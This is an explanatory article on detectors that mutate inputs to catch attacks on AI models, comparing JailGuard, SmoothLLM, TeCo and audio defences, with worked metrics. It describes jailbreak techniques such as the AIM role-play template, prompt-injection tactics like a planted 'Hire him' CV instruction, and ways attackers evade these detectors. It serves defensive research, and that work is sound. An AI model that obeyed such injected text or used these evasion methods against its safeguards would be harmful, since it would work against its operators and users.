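# Combining input mutators to detect attacks a detector was not tuned for

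## Why altering an input can reveal an attack

A machine-learning model turns an input, such as a photograph or a typed question, into an output, such as a label or a paragraph of text. Attackers can prepare inputs that make a model produce outputs its operators don't want. A detector can catch such an input by altering it slightly in several ways, running the altered copies through a model, and checking whether the outputs agree. Each procedure for altering an input is called a mutator, and each altered copy is a variant. The model that the detector protects is the target model, which usually also processes the variants. Mutators may insert stray punctuation, blur an image, or translate a text into another language and back. No single mutator disrupts every attack, so designers combine several, hoping to also catch attacks they never tested.

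### The attacks

The oldest of these attacks is the adversarial example, which fools an image classifier. An attacker shifts some pixel values in a picture of a cat by amounts a person would hardly notice, and the classifier labels the picture a dog. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with first observing this weakness in deep neural networks. Attackers normally use an optimisation procedure to search for a small change that flips the label.

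A jailbreak gets a language model to produce content that its safety training should make it refuse. In some jailbreaks, the attacker types a forbidden request and appends a string of odd characters that a search algorithm has found to make the model answer. People write others themselves. In one well-known template, the user asks the model to write a story about AIM, an "always intelligent and Machiavellian" chatbot that never refuses, and then asks AIM the forbidden question. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), also includes jailbreaks that one language model writes and refines to use against another.

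Prompt injection plants text in a model's input so that the model does the attacker's task instead of the user's. *JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls this hijacking and gives the example of a company that screens job applications with a language model. An applicant's CV contains a planted instruction that makes the model answer "Hire him" whatever the rest of the CV contains. This answer looks harmless, so a filter for toxic text doesn't catch it. In a jailbreak the attacker is the model's own user, but injected text often comes from a third party, and the user is then frequently the victim.

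### What the detector does

A detector decides whether an input is an attack. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with a defence that tries to make the model answer correctly despite the attack.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the procedure with two prompts. The benign one asks for a lettered list of red wines that go with ribeye steak. The other attacks a model that sorts spam. The sender of a lottery scam has added text that redirects the model to judge unrelated content, so that it answers "Not spam".

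1. Alter. The detector makes several variants of the prompt, for instance by dropping punctuation marks or the string "[Mask]" into random places. The number of variants is the query budget, N, which Zhang and colleagues set at eight.
2. Query. The target model answers every variant.
3. Compare. The detector computes a divergence, a number that measures how much the answers differ from one another.
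4. Decide. If the divergence reaches a threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

The wine request should come back as eight lists that differ in wording and hardly at all in substance. With the scam, some edits damage the planted text enough for the model to return to its proper job and answer "Spam", while other variants still get "Not spam". Zhang and colleagues measured a divergence of 1.12 for this attack, far above their threshold of 0.02. (A rival detector, which simply asked a language model to pick out attacks, flagged the wine request, seemingly because of the word "bullets".)

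Tuning a detector means using example inputs to choose which mutators to use, how often to use each one, and where to set the threshold. Zhang and colleagues tuned theirs on 70% of a collection that covers 15 attack types, using an optimisation tool to search for the best set of mutators and their probabilities. They regard these settings as specific to the model and advise users to tune again on their own system.

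A designer can set the threshold without attack examples. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing*, set theirs from normal images only, because sensitivity to alteration varies between attacks and is unknown for a new one. A designer who accepts false alarms on 5% of benign inputs can score a set of benign inputs and put the threshold at the 95th percentile. This works only if the benign set resembles real traffic. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested this approach on jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal signals. One detector, with its threshold set for 5% false alarms on curated instructions, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of real users' harmless prompts, depending on the language model. Those detectors don't use mutators, but a divergence threshold carries the same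 risk.

### The fragility assumption

An input's disruption rate, q, is the probability that one variant of it gets a materially different answer than the original does. The method depends on the assumption that q is higher for attacks than for ordinary requests.

Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that attackers build their inputs either through a long search or on a crafted template, and a small change to the result can make the attack fail. A search tries candidates until one works on the model, and an ordinary search doesn't favor candidates that would still work with a few characters changed. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found this fragility in jailbreak suffixes, the strings of odd characters described above. Changing a small percentage of a suffix's characters cut its success rate on two open language models, often by more than a factor of ten. For their mathematics,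 they also assume that a suffix is "k-unstable", which means the attack fails exactly when k or more of its characters change. They call this a simplifying assumption, and it is hard to believe literally, since which characters change presumably matters as well as how many.

Wang and colleagues measured the share of random alterations that change an image's label, which is q under another name. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they made 1,000 variants of each image. With the smallest alterations, normal images changed label 0.13% of the time, while images from four kinds of attack did so between 4.9% and 10.4% of the time. Attack images therefore still kept their false label in about 90% to 95% of variants. Larger alterations raised the rates for attack images to between 17% and 27%, but also raised the rate for normal images to 6.3%. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference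 between normal and attack images to adversarial images being thinly scattered among normal ones, so that a random step away from an adversarial image usually lands on a normal one.

The argument is weaker for template attacks. The AIM story is a long passage of ordinary English, and a model that can handle a typo in a wine request can presumably handle one in the story. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the attacks that got past their random edits mostly relied on complex templates and invented scenes.

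The claim that attacks are fragile is empirical, and it may not hold for every attack. A semantic attack, which is written in fluent language and works through its meaning, may work just as well after a few characters change. An attacker can also design an attack to survive alteration. Vassilev and colleagues describe a technique called expectation over transformation, which accounts for expected alterations, such as a change of viewing angle, when searching for an adversarial image. Zhang and colleagues concede that their detector may fail on some unseen attacks.

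Conversely, harmless inputs can be fragile. Wang and colleagues also tested digits that the classifier got wrong with no attacker involved. The smallest alterations changed the labels of these digits 3.7% of the time, a rate much closer to that of attacks than to that of normal images. They define any mislabelled image as adversarial, so they would count flagging one as a success, but it is a false alarm for an operator who wants to know about attackers. Harmless text can be fragile too, because a small change to one word can change what the user is asking for.

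### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector runs on 1,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks, with these invented results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign inputs | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of attacks that raise an alarm (80 of 100, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that raise one (45 of 900, or 5%). Precision is the share of alarms that are correct (80 of 125, or 64%). Accuracy is the share of all inputs that the detector classifies correctly (935 of 1,000, or 93.5%).

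Accuracy makes a detector look better than it is when attacks are rare. A detector that never raised an alarm would be 90% accurate on these inputs. Precision also depends on the proportion of attacks. If the same 100 attacks were among 100,000 inputs, with recall and the false-positive rate unchanged, the detector would raise 4,995 false alarms and 80 true ones, a precision of 1.6%. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy, precision and recall on a collection with 1.5 benign inputs for every attack, so their precision would not carry over to a service where attacks are scarce. Recall and the false-positive rate do not change with the proportion of attacks, so they are better for comparing detectors.

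Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless inputs, so recall and the false-positive rate both rise. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold, and AUROC is the area under that curve. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign input, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

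An operator, however, runs the detector at one threshold, usually a strict one. If a group of attacks all score above 95% of benign inputs and below the remaining 5%, their AUROC is 0.95, which looks excellent. But with the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, the detector misses all of them. Tehabsim and colleagues found real cases where AUROC was high but recall was low for a particular attack method. They recommend reporting recall separately for each method at a stated low false-positive rate, and I think would-be buyers of a detector have good reason to ask for those numbers first.

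### How new is a new attack?

"Works on unseen attacks" can mean at least three things, and they differ a great deal in difficulty.

- The attack may be a new example of a known type. The designers tuned on prompts built from the AIM template, and the next attacker uses the same template with a different question.
- It may be a new type in a known family. The designers tuned on role-play jailbreaks, and the attacker turns up with a searched-for suffix, which is also a jailbreak but works by other means.
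- It may belong to a new family. The designers tuned only on jailbreaks, and the attack is a prompt injection, with a different goal and often a different person behind it.

Strictly, an attack type is unseen only if there are no examples of it in the data used to choose the mutators, their probabilities or the threshold. Researchers usually test a detector by randomly splitting one collection into a tuning part and a test part, which measures performance only on new examples of known types. Zhang and colleagues split their collection this way, so every attack type with more than a handful of prompts almost certainly appears in both parts. Their main figures also cover the whole collection, including the tuning examples.

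A harder test holds back every example of one method until the end. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports such a test of AdvGuard, a detector of attacks that make a model reveal its hidden instructions. AdvGuard caught 99.98% of attacks on average across four held-out "families", with no false positives. But all four are ways of extracting the same hidden instructions, so by the scheme above they are new types in a known family. Researchers use the word "family" loosely, so it helps to check what each paper held out.

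Another option is to hold out a whole dataset. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, cites work in which random splits inflated the area under the curve by several points compared with leaving one dataset out. In the same work, several detectors in production failed on indirect attacks, where the instruction is in a document the model reads.

### From image classifiers to language models

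Early work on checking a model's answer against its answers to altered inputs used image classifiers. In 2017, Xu and colleagues introduced feature squeezing, which compares a classifier's prediction on an image with its predictions on simplified copies. A year later, Wang and colleagues adapted mutation testing, in which software engineers make small changes to a program to see whether its tests detect them. Their detector generates random variants of an image and counts label changes until a statistical test can determine whether the label changes more often than it would for a normal image.

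Language models' answers are harder to compare than labels, because two paragraphs can differ in every sentence and still mean the same thing. Robey and colleagues avoided this problem in 2023 by checking only whether each answer amounts to a jailbreak. Their method makes random character edits to the input, takes a majority vote over the answers and returns one that agrees with the majority. The vote needs a test for jailbroken answers, such as a list of refusal phrases, but such a list doesn't help detect a hijacked spam filter. Zhang and colleagues instead compare the answers with one another, which let them cover jailbreaks and prompt injection, in text and in images, with 18 mutators. *SALLIE* (2026), which proposes reading a model's hidden states rather than its answers, credits both methods with working on models whose internals the defender can't access, but lists repeated calls to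 the model as their drawback.

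## What each mutator does and which attacks it disrupts

Zhang and colleagues built eight mutators for text and ten for images. They sort the text mutators by how much of the prompt an edit changes: a few characters, a word, or the whole text. All their examples alter the AIM jailbreak, so the effects are easy to compare.

### Text mutators

Four mutators edit characters at random places.

- Random replacement overwrites a character and the ones after it with the string "[Mask]", so the prompt keeps its length.
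- Random insertion adds the same string after a character and removes nothing.
- Random deletion removes characters.
- Punctuation insertion scatters stray marks such as "!" and ";" through the text.

In the first three mutators, each character has a 0.005 chance of triggering an edit, or five edits per 1,000 characters on average, so long prompts get many more edits than short ones. The request for red wines in the previous section has 77 characters, so random insertion would leave it unchanged about 68% of the time (0.995 to the power of 77). A 1,500-character role-play story would get seven or eight edits on average and would almost never be left unchanged. Some of the difference the detector measures between attacks and benign questions may therefore come from length rather than fragility. A long, harmless document would be a fairer comparison for a long jailbreak than a one-line question.

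The fifth mutator, synonym replacement, swaps whole words for synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. The substitutes can be odd, as when "hypothetical story" in the AIM prompt became "supposititious fib". A model can probably still follow the new phrase, but it no longer means quite the same thing.

The sixth mutator, translation, translates the whole prompt into a randomly chosen language and then back into the original. Zhang and colleagues expected this to reword attack templates and drop meaningless strings while preserving an ordinary instruction. In their example, it also changed the chatbot's name from AIM to "end" and removed the negation from the rule that AIM never tells the user "it can't do something". A better translator would presumably do less damage to the attack, so this mutator's results depend partly on the translation system.

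### Targeted mutators

The complex templates that got past the random edits tended to be repetitive. A role-play jailbreak keeps returning to its character's name and rules, whereas Zhang and colleagues saw little such repetition in benign prompts. They wrote two more mutators, targeted replacement and targeted insertion, that concentrate their edits on the repetitive parts:

1. Count how often each word occurs in the prompt.
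2. Split the prompt into sentences, and score each sentence by adding up the counts of its words.
3. Mark the three sentences with the highest scores as important.
4. Go through the prompt character by character. Edit with probability 0.005 outside the important sentences and 0.025 inside them.

"AIM" occurs 19 times in the example prompt, and "Niccolo", the narrator's name, occurs eight times. In one of the sentences the mutator picks out, Niccolo asks AIM questions and AIM always sends an unfiltered response. The sentence's two mentions of AIM and one of Niccolo alone contribute 46 points. The sentence is also a large part of the attack, since it sets up the story in which the chatbot always answers.

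A 100-character sentence has a 61% chance of going unedited at the base rate and an 8% chance at five times that rate.

The scoring is crude, however. It adds up word counts without dividing by sentence length, so it favors long sentences. The published procedure also has no step to discount common words, so "the" and "a" add to the score just as "AIM" does. Harmless text can be repetitive too, so the mutator would also heavily edit a lease that names the tenant in every clause. In a prompt of exactly three sentences, all three count as important, so the mutator edits the whole prompt five times as heavily.

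### Image mutators

The ten image mutators form three groups. Zhang and colleagues took most of the mutators from data augmentation, the practice of training image models on altered copies of their training pictures.

| Group | Mutator | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | Horizontal flip | Mirrors the image left to right |
| | Vertical flip | Turns the image upside down as a mirror image |
| | Random rotation | Rotates by up to 180 degrees and trims what no longer fits |
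| | Crop and resize | Cuts out a random part and changes its size |
| Regional | Random mask | Puts a small black patch in a random place |
| Photometric | Random solarization | Inverts pixel values above a random threshold |
| | Random grayscale | Removes the color |
| | Gaussian blur | Smooths away fine detail |
| | Color jitter | Shifts brightness and hue |
| | Random posterization | Reduces the number of distinct color values |

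Geometric mutators move pixels without changing their values. They should disrupt an attack that relies on the position or orientation of something in the picture, such as a written instruction that the model must read. A mask can cover part of such an instruction. Photometric mutators change pixel values but leave everything in place. Blurring and posterizing should therefore work best on adversarial examples and have less effect on large, legible lettering.

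Flips and rotations can also change a picture's meaning. A horizontal flip changes the correct answer to a benign question about whether an arrow points left or right, so the model should change its response.

### The test data and models

Zhang and colleagues assembled 11,000 items. The 10,000 text items are 2,000 jailbreaks, 2,000 prompt injections and 6,000 benign prompts sampled from public instruction datasets. The 1,000 image items are 400 attacks and 600 benign inputs.

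There are 12 types of text attack, seven of them jailbreaks:

- Template-based attacks use more than 50 templates that people wrote, many of them long role-play scripts like AIM.
- GPTFuzz mutates templates of this kind to generate new ones.
- TAP and PAIR use a language model to write a fluent prompt and refine it until it works.
- DeepInception nests the forbidden request inside scenes within scenes.
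- Jailbroken exploits known failures of safety training.
- Parameters changes the model's generation settings.

The five types of prompt injection differ mainly in how they make the model abandon its original task. The simplest adds the attacker's instruction to the data. Others add a fake answer so that the task seems complete, tell the model to ignore the context, or use special characters such as line breaks to set the instruction apart. The fifth combines several of these methods.

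Two of the three image attacks embed words in a picture, either on a blank background or in a scene from an image generator. The third hides an adversarial perturbation in the pixels.

Every attack in the collection worked on the unaltered target model. For the text jailbreaks, Zhang and colleagues kept only prompts whose answers scored five out of five for fulfilling the forbidden request, and two of the researchers then checked those prompts by hand. Only two of the 300 generated DeepInception prompts passed this screening. A mutator's detection rate on DeepInception can therefore only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so the rate is uninformative.

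The target models, both from 2023, were GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 for text and the open model MiniGPT-4 for images. Newer models may read mutated text more easily, which would make their answers to benign prompts more consistent but could also help an attack work despite the mutation.

Zhang and colleagues ran one small test of 100 attacks on a later model, GPT-4o. Detection rose by 2% to 13%, depending on the mutator. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because they had chosen attacks that worked on GPT-3.5. GPT-4o may have refused every variant of some attacks, and the detector counts unanimous refusal as an attack. The test also included no benign prompts, so it doesn't show whether false alarms rose or fell.

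### Which edits catch which attacks

Character edits do worst on long templates. Punctuation insertion had the lowest detection rate of any mutator on the template-based and GPTFuzz attacks. The amount of editing seems to matter. Zhang and colleagues ran Robey and colleagues' method, setting it to alter 10% of the characters, and its random insertions caught 90.32% of GPTFuzz attacks but only 55.56% of Parameters attacks and 62.80% of Jailbroken ones. The two methods also turn answers into decisions differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of heavier editing.

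Translation does much better on long templates. It caught 90.31% of template-based attacks and 88.84% of Jailbroken ones, presumably because it rewrites every sentence of the template, including the names and rules the attack depends on.

Synonym replacement caught 96.84% of TAP attacks. A TAP prompt is fluent English with no fragile string of characters, but its exact wording was refined repeatedly against a model. Changing a few words may undo enough of that refinement to make the model refuse again. This is a guess, since Zhang and colleagues report the rate but did not test its cause.

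Synonym replacement was also the best mutator against the simplest prompt injection. Its effectiveness against long jailbreaks is less clear. Zhang and colleagues say in one place that it is notably worse than most other mutators on template-based attacks, but elsewhere they list it with translation as effective on long jailbreaks. The TAP figure doesn't resolve this discrepancy, because TAP doesn't use the human-written templates.

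The targeted mutators outperform their random counterparts mainly on long, complicated prompts, as expected from their design. Because no mutator did best on every attack, Zhang and colleagues combined punctuation insertion, targeted insertion and translation. The combination exceeded 70% detection on ten of the 12 text attack types.

Some attacks survive every mutator. In one TAP prompt, a supposed story writer asks how a character could carry valuables across a border without arousing suspicion. The target model treats this as an ordinary question about fiction, even after an edit. The request itself is close to the line between what the model will answer and what it will refuse, so the prompt has no fragile disguise for a mutator to break. The variants all get similar answers, so the detector lets the prompt through.

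### Stronger edits change more benign answers

The two mutators that reword a prompt raised the most false alarms. Only 72.48% of benign prompts passed without an alarm under synonym replacement, and 79.27% under translation. The table gives each text mutator's recall and a false-positive rate calculated from Zhang and colleagues' precision and recall. All eight mutators used the same alarm threshold.

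| Text mutator | Attacks caught | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation insertion | 65.7% | 8.1% |
| Random insertion | 70.2% | 11.3% |
| Random deletion | 75.4% | 12.9% |
| Random replacement | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Targeted insertion | 79.2% | 11.6% |
| Synonym replacement | 79.3% | 27.5% |
| Translation | 83.4% | 20.7% |
| Targeted replacement | 84.2% | 19.5% |

Random insertion and random replacement can be compared most directly, because they use the same string at the same rate. Insertion splits a word but keeps all its letters, while replacement overwrites some of them. Replacement caught eight more of every hundred attacks than insertion did, but it also flagged six more of every hundred benign prompts.

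Catching more attacks doesn't always raise false alarms by the same amount, however. Targeted insertion caught almost exactly as many attacks as synonym replacement, with fewer than half as many false alarms. It caught nine percentage points more attacks than random insertion, with almost no increase in false alarms. At least on these prompts, putting the edits where attacks tend to be repetitive evidently worked better than spreading stronger edits over the whole prompt.

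The image mutators differed much less from one another. Recall ranged from 72.5% for crop and resize to 80% for the vertical flip, and by the same calculation their false-positive rates were between 16% and 23%. With only 400 attacks and 600 benign inputs, some of those differences could be due to chance.

Even a perfectly gentle mutator would not remove all the false alarms, because some benign requests get different answers every time without any edit. One of Zhang and colleagues' examples asks for name suggestions for a friendly group on Telegram, a messaging service. The model can offer a completely new list on each run, so the divergence is high even if the prompt is unchanged. Zhang and colleagues identify open-ended requests like this as the main cause of their false positives.

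For such a request, the disruption rate q partly measures the model's own randomness. Sending the unedited prompt several times would show how much the responses diverge without any edits, but this requires more queries. Making the edits milder would, alone, help little on these prompts.

Harmless requests that look dangerous cause a related problem. A model's safety training makes it refuse them only some of the time, and a mixture of refusals and answers looks like a disrupted attack. Alarming words don't always have this effect. Other detectors blocked a benign prompt that asked for the code of a "fake chatbot" web page, but under Zhang and colleagues' mutators its divergence stayed between 0.002 and 0.013, below the threshold of 0.02.

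### Image corruptions against backdoors

*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced TeCo, an earlier detector that uses the unevenness between mutators to detect backdoors. An attacker plants a backdoor by tampering with a model's training so that a chosen pattern, the trigger, later produces a chosen label. TeCo applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, and makes each one more severe in up to five steps until the label changes. It then measures how much the severity needed to change the label varies across the 15 corruptions. A clean image tends to lose its label at similar severities under most corruptions. An image with a trigger may keep its false label through all five steps under one corruption and lose it at the first step under another, so TeCo flags images with a wide spread.

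Across seven attacks and several datasets and models, TeCo's AUROC averaged 0.943, with a low of 0.682 for one combination of attack, dataset and model. TeCo can need 75 variants for a single image. Liu and colleagues also trained backdoored models to respond to corruption the same way with and without the trigger. In one test, AUROC fell from 0.868 to 0.591 while the attack still succeeded about 92% of the time, although the same attack failed to evade TeCo on two other datasets. *TED-LaST* (2025), which proposes a rival defence, also describes adaptive attacks that evade TeCo by making the model's behavior consistent across corruption levels.

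Later work extended the idea and exposed its limits. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) applies a similar consistency test to models that locate objects in a scene. In *DetectViT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested TeCo on newer backdoors in vision transformers, which process images in most multimodal models. On one backdoor, TeCo barely distinguished triggered images from clean ones, flagging 55% of the former and 51.76% of the latter. On another, it caught 99.2% of triggered images but still flagged 39.52% of clean ones. It took between 1.8 and 4.3 seconds per image, and it couldn't run on a model that answers in free text because it needs a label to track. Huang and colleagues were promoting a competing detector, which uses the network's attention weights instead of making variants, so independent tests would be welcome. *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack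 on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) also found that input transformations gave uneven protection and made the model less useful on benign inputs.

### Audio processing against altered speech

Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita combined audio mutators before TeCo, in *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2018). They used a small speech model that recognizes single words, and passed each clip through six mutators: four compression formats (MP3, AAC, Opus and Speex), a filter that keeps only a middle band of frequencies, and a mutator that shifts the sound between stereo channels and lengthens it by 1%. Each mutator that changed the recognized word counted as a vote for an alarm.

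On 1,800 altered and 1,800 benign clips, Speex, a format designed for speech, was the best single method, with 88.5% recall and 93.7% precision. The filter caught only 40.6% of attacks, but 97.3% of its alarms were correct. Flagging a clip when at least two of the six methods flagged it gave 91.2% recall and 93.5% precision, a modest gain over Speex alone. All the attack clips came from one attack method, and the researchers chose the two-vote rule using examples of it, so the result doesn't show how well the rule detects unseen attack types.

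In the attack clips that the detector missed, the attacker's changes lay at lower frequencies, closer to those of human speech, where processing can't remove them without also damaging the words. Many of the false alarms came from benign clips that the model had trouble recognizing anyway. It recognized 92.7% of the benign clips that raised no alarm, but only 40.4% of those that did. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with misread digits.

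Speech models have changed a great deal since Zhang and colleagues left audio mutators for future work. Attackers can now exploit accents, noise and recording artifacts, as well as words, in language models that accept sound. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), a survey that also tests ten open models, finds that earlier studies differ too much in their models, prompts and measures to establish which defences leave benign use intact.

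## Turning many answers into one decision

After the target model has answered every variant, the detector must combine the answers into one decision. JailGuard, by Zhang and colleagues, measures how much the answers differ, and one odd answer can be enough to raise an alarm. SmoothLLM, by Robey and colleagues, labels each answer as jailbroken or not and goes with the majority, so it can reach the opposite decision from the same eight answers.

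### JailGuard's divergence score

JailGuard calculates its score in five steps.

1. Turn each answer into a vector, which is a list of numbers. JailGuard takes a ready-made vector for each word from a software library called spaCy and averages them.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of answers. It is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. Each answer now has a row of N similarities, including its similarity to itself.
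3. Divide each row by its total, so that it adds up to 1 like a probability distribution.
4. Compute the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between every pair of rows. For rows P and Q, this means working out P × ln(P/Q) in each column and adding up the results. Identical rows have a divergence of zero.
5. Raise an alarm if any of these divergences reaches the threshold, which is 0.02 for text and 0.025 for images.

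Suppose there are three answers, of which A and B are similar and C is different:

| Answer | Similarity to A, B, C | Row after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0.95, 0.4 | 0.426, 0.404, 0.170 |
| B | 0.95, 1, 0.4 | 0.404, 0.426, 0.170 |
| C | 0.4, 0.4, 1 | 0.222, 0.222, 0.556 |

The divergence between A and B is 0.426 × ln(0.426/0.404) + 0.404 × ln(0.404/0.426) + 0.170 × ln(0.170/0.170), or about 0.001. The same calculation for A and C gives about 0.317, almost 16 times the text threshold, so JailGuard raises an alarm. KL divergence depends on the order of the rows, and starting from C instead of A gives 0.380. JailGuard computes both, so the larger value determines whether it raises an alarm.

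A single odd answer has nearly as much effect among eight answers as it does among fewer. If seven answers are identical and the eighth has a similarity of 0.4 to them, the largest divergence is 0.23. The detector raises an alarm whenever the eighth answer's similarity to the others is below about 0.75.

Averaging word vectors discards word order, so "the bank owes the customer" and "the customer owes the bank" get the same vector. A long passage that two answers share can also outweigh the part where they differ. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) describes this failure in prefix-injection attacks, where the attacker tells the model to start its answer with a set phrase. A refusal and a harmful answer that both start with the phrase can look so similar that JailGuard misses the attack.

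The same paper describes a false alarm that JailGuard raised when a user asked a model to read a blurry CAPTCHA, the distorted text that websites use to keep out bots. The model read the letters as "takrth" in one answer, "lartc" in another and "anrth" in a third, and the answers differed enough to trigger the alarm.

### Choosing the threshold and the measure

Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.001 to 1 on the tuning part of their data. Text mutators were usually most accurate between 0.01 and 0.05, and most stayed about 80% accurate up to 0.1, so the exact choice of 0.02 mattered little on these prompts. Image mutators were usually most accurate between 0.01 and 0.03. For some of them, such as the random mask, accuracy dropped sharply over one range as the threshold rose and then recovered, because many attacks but few benign inputs had divergences in that range.

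Both thresholds were chosen largely for accuracy, on data in which 40% of inputs were attacks. Where attacks are rarer, false alarms make up more of the errors, so the most accurate threshold would be higher.

They also tested other ways to turn answers into vectors, using 1,000 text inputs and averaging accuracy across the eight text mutators. The standard spaCy model scored 81.70%, a larger spaCy model 81.90%, and BERT, an older language model, 80.20%. They kept the standard model because it was the smallest. The differences are small, so the choice among these three probably matters little. But all three methods average over the words of an answer, and none of the models was trained to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. A model trained to do that might do better on shared openings.

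Another test replaced KL divergence with mean squared error, which skips the rescaling, subtracts one row of similarities from another, squares the differences and averages them. In the example above, it gives 0.002 for A and B and 0.341 for A and C, so it separates the odd answer just as clearly. Zhang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1 for this measure. With seven identical answers and one odd one, that threshold would raise an alarm when the odd answer's similarity to the others is below about 0.68, close to the 0.75 for KL divergence.

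Mean squared error averaged 78.20% accuracy on another 1,000 text inputs, compared with 80.40% for KL divergence. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks and benign prompts had similar error values, which made the results sensitive to the threshold. They still consider mean squared error a reasonable substitute where computing power is limited. The similarity table seems to matter more than the formula JailGuard applies to it.

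### When all the answers agree

If the mutators disrupt a jailbreak in every variant, the model refuses every time. The refusals resemble one another, so their divergence is low, and JailGuard would miss the attacks its mutators disrupt most reliably if it relied on divergence alone. It therefore also raises an alarm whenever every answer contains a refusal phrase, whatever the divergence. This rule also flags harmless prompts that the model always refuses, but their senders probably wouldn't have got a useful answer anyway.

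The extra rule doesn't cover prompt injection. Suppose the mutators break the planted text in all eight variants of the lottery scam, so the model answers "Spam" eight times. Because the answers agree and none is a refusal, JailGuard raises no alarm, and the system runs the original prompt with the injection intact. If disrupted answers always agree with one another, this happens with probability q^N, where q is the chance that a mutation disrupts the injection and N is the number of variants. That is negligible at q = 0.3, but at q = 0.9 and N = 8 it is 43%. The detector could catch these attacks by also running the original prompt and comparing its answer with the others.

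JailGuard also misses attacks that still work after every edit, such as the TAP prompt about carrying valuables across a border, because it "interprets consistency as safety" (*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*). No threshold can fix this, because the answers are alike. A separate check for harmful content could catch some of these attacks.

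### SmoothLLM's majority vote

SmoothLLM returns a random answer from the side that wins the vote. A tie counts as safe, so with eight copies the defence succeeds if at least four fail to jailbreak the model.

Let q be the probability that one copy fails to jailbreak the model, which for a jailbreak is essentially the disruption rate. Robey and colleagues treat the copies as independent coin flips that land heads with probability q. The probability that SmoothLLM stops the attack is then the binomial sum

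P(stopped) = Σ C(N, t) × q^t × (1 − q)^(N − t), for t from N/2 (rounded up) to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N.

To calculate q, they assume that a suffix fails exactly when k or more of its characters change. Their average attack prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, about 95 of them in the suffix. Altering 10% of the prompt changes 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix on average. If five changes are enough to break the suffix, the attack fails on almost every copy, and the vote is nearly certain to stop it.

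The guarantee depends on that assumption, which Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) say in *Towards Realistic Guarantees* rarely holds in practice. Their version allows a small probability, ε, that the attack survives k changes, and uses measured attack success rates to calculate a lower bound on the probability that SmoothLLM stops it. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) point out in *Breaking the Assumptions* that if the attack lies in the meaning of the whole prompt, q can be close to zero, and the vote then offers no protection.

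For attacks that add a suffix found by search, Robey and colleagues count an answer as jailbroken if it contains no phrase from a list that includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". Their list for closed models also includes "illegal", "creativity" and "awesome coffee", so a helpful answer about tenancy law could count as a refusal because it uses the word "illegal". For other attacks, they use a language model as the judge.

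### One odd answer or four

Suppose instead that one disrupted variant is enough to raise an alarm. If each of the N variants is disrupted independently with probability q, the probability that none is disrupted is (1 − q)^N, so the probability of an alarm is 1 − (1 − q)^N. JailGuard comes close to this rule when a disrupted answer differs clearly from the rest, except in the unanimous cases described above.

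The table compares alarm rules at N = 8 for an attack with q = 0.30 and a benign input with q = 0.02. The last row corresponds to SmoothLLM's ordinary vote.

| Disrupted variants needed | Attacks caught | Benign inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 15% |
| 2 | 74% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 45% | 0.04% |
| 4 | 19% | 0.001% |

A single altered copy would stop this attack 30% of the time, which is more often than the vote over eight copies does. Majority voting helps when the attack fails on most copies. At q = 0.9, which is plausible for a fragile suffix, the four-variant rule stops the attack more than 99.9% of the time. On these numbers, an operator who can tolerate only 1% false alarms would do best with the two-variant rule.

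In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, SmoothLLM altered 10% of the characters in eight copies of a role-play jailbreak, but only one copy got a refusal, so the vote let the attack through. JailGuard would normally raise an alarm when one answer differs this much from the other seven.

SmoothLLM's vote can use a margin other than a simple majority. Robey and colleagues tried a version in which one safe answer out of ten was enough for a verdict of "safe", and they report that it stopped about as many attacks as the ordinary vote. Puzzlingly, the published description says that after a "safe" verdict, this version returns the model's answer to the original prompt. If that prompt is a working jailbreak, the attacker would seem to get the harmful answer.

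### Why the variants may not be independent

Both formulas assume that variants are independent and equally likely to disrupt the attack. Some mutators can't produce eight different variants. A horizontal flip gives the same picture every time, and light random edits often leave a short prompt unchanged. If the model is also set to give the same answer to identical inputs, eight queries may produce only two or three distinct answers.

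Using one average q for a whole collection of inputs causes a larger problem. Suppose that half of the attacks have q = 0.6 and the other half survive every edit. The average is still 0.30, but the one-variant rule catches only 50% of attacks instead of 94%, because it catches nearly all of the first half and none of the second.

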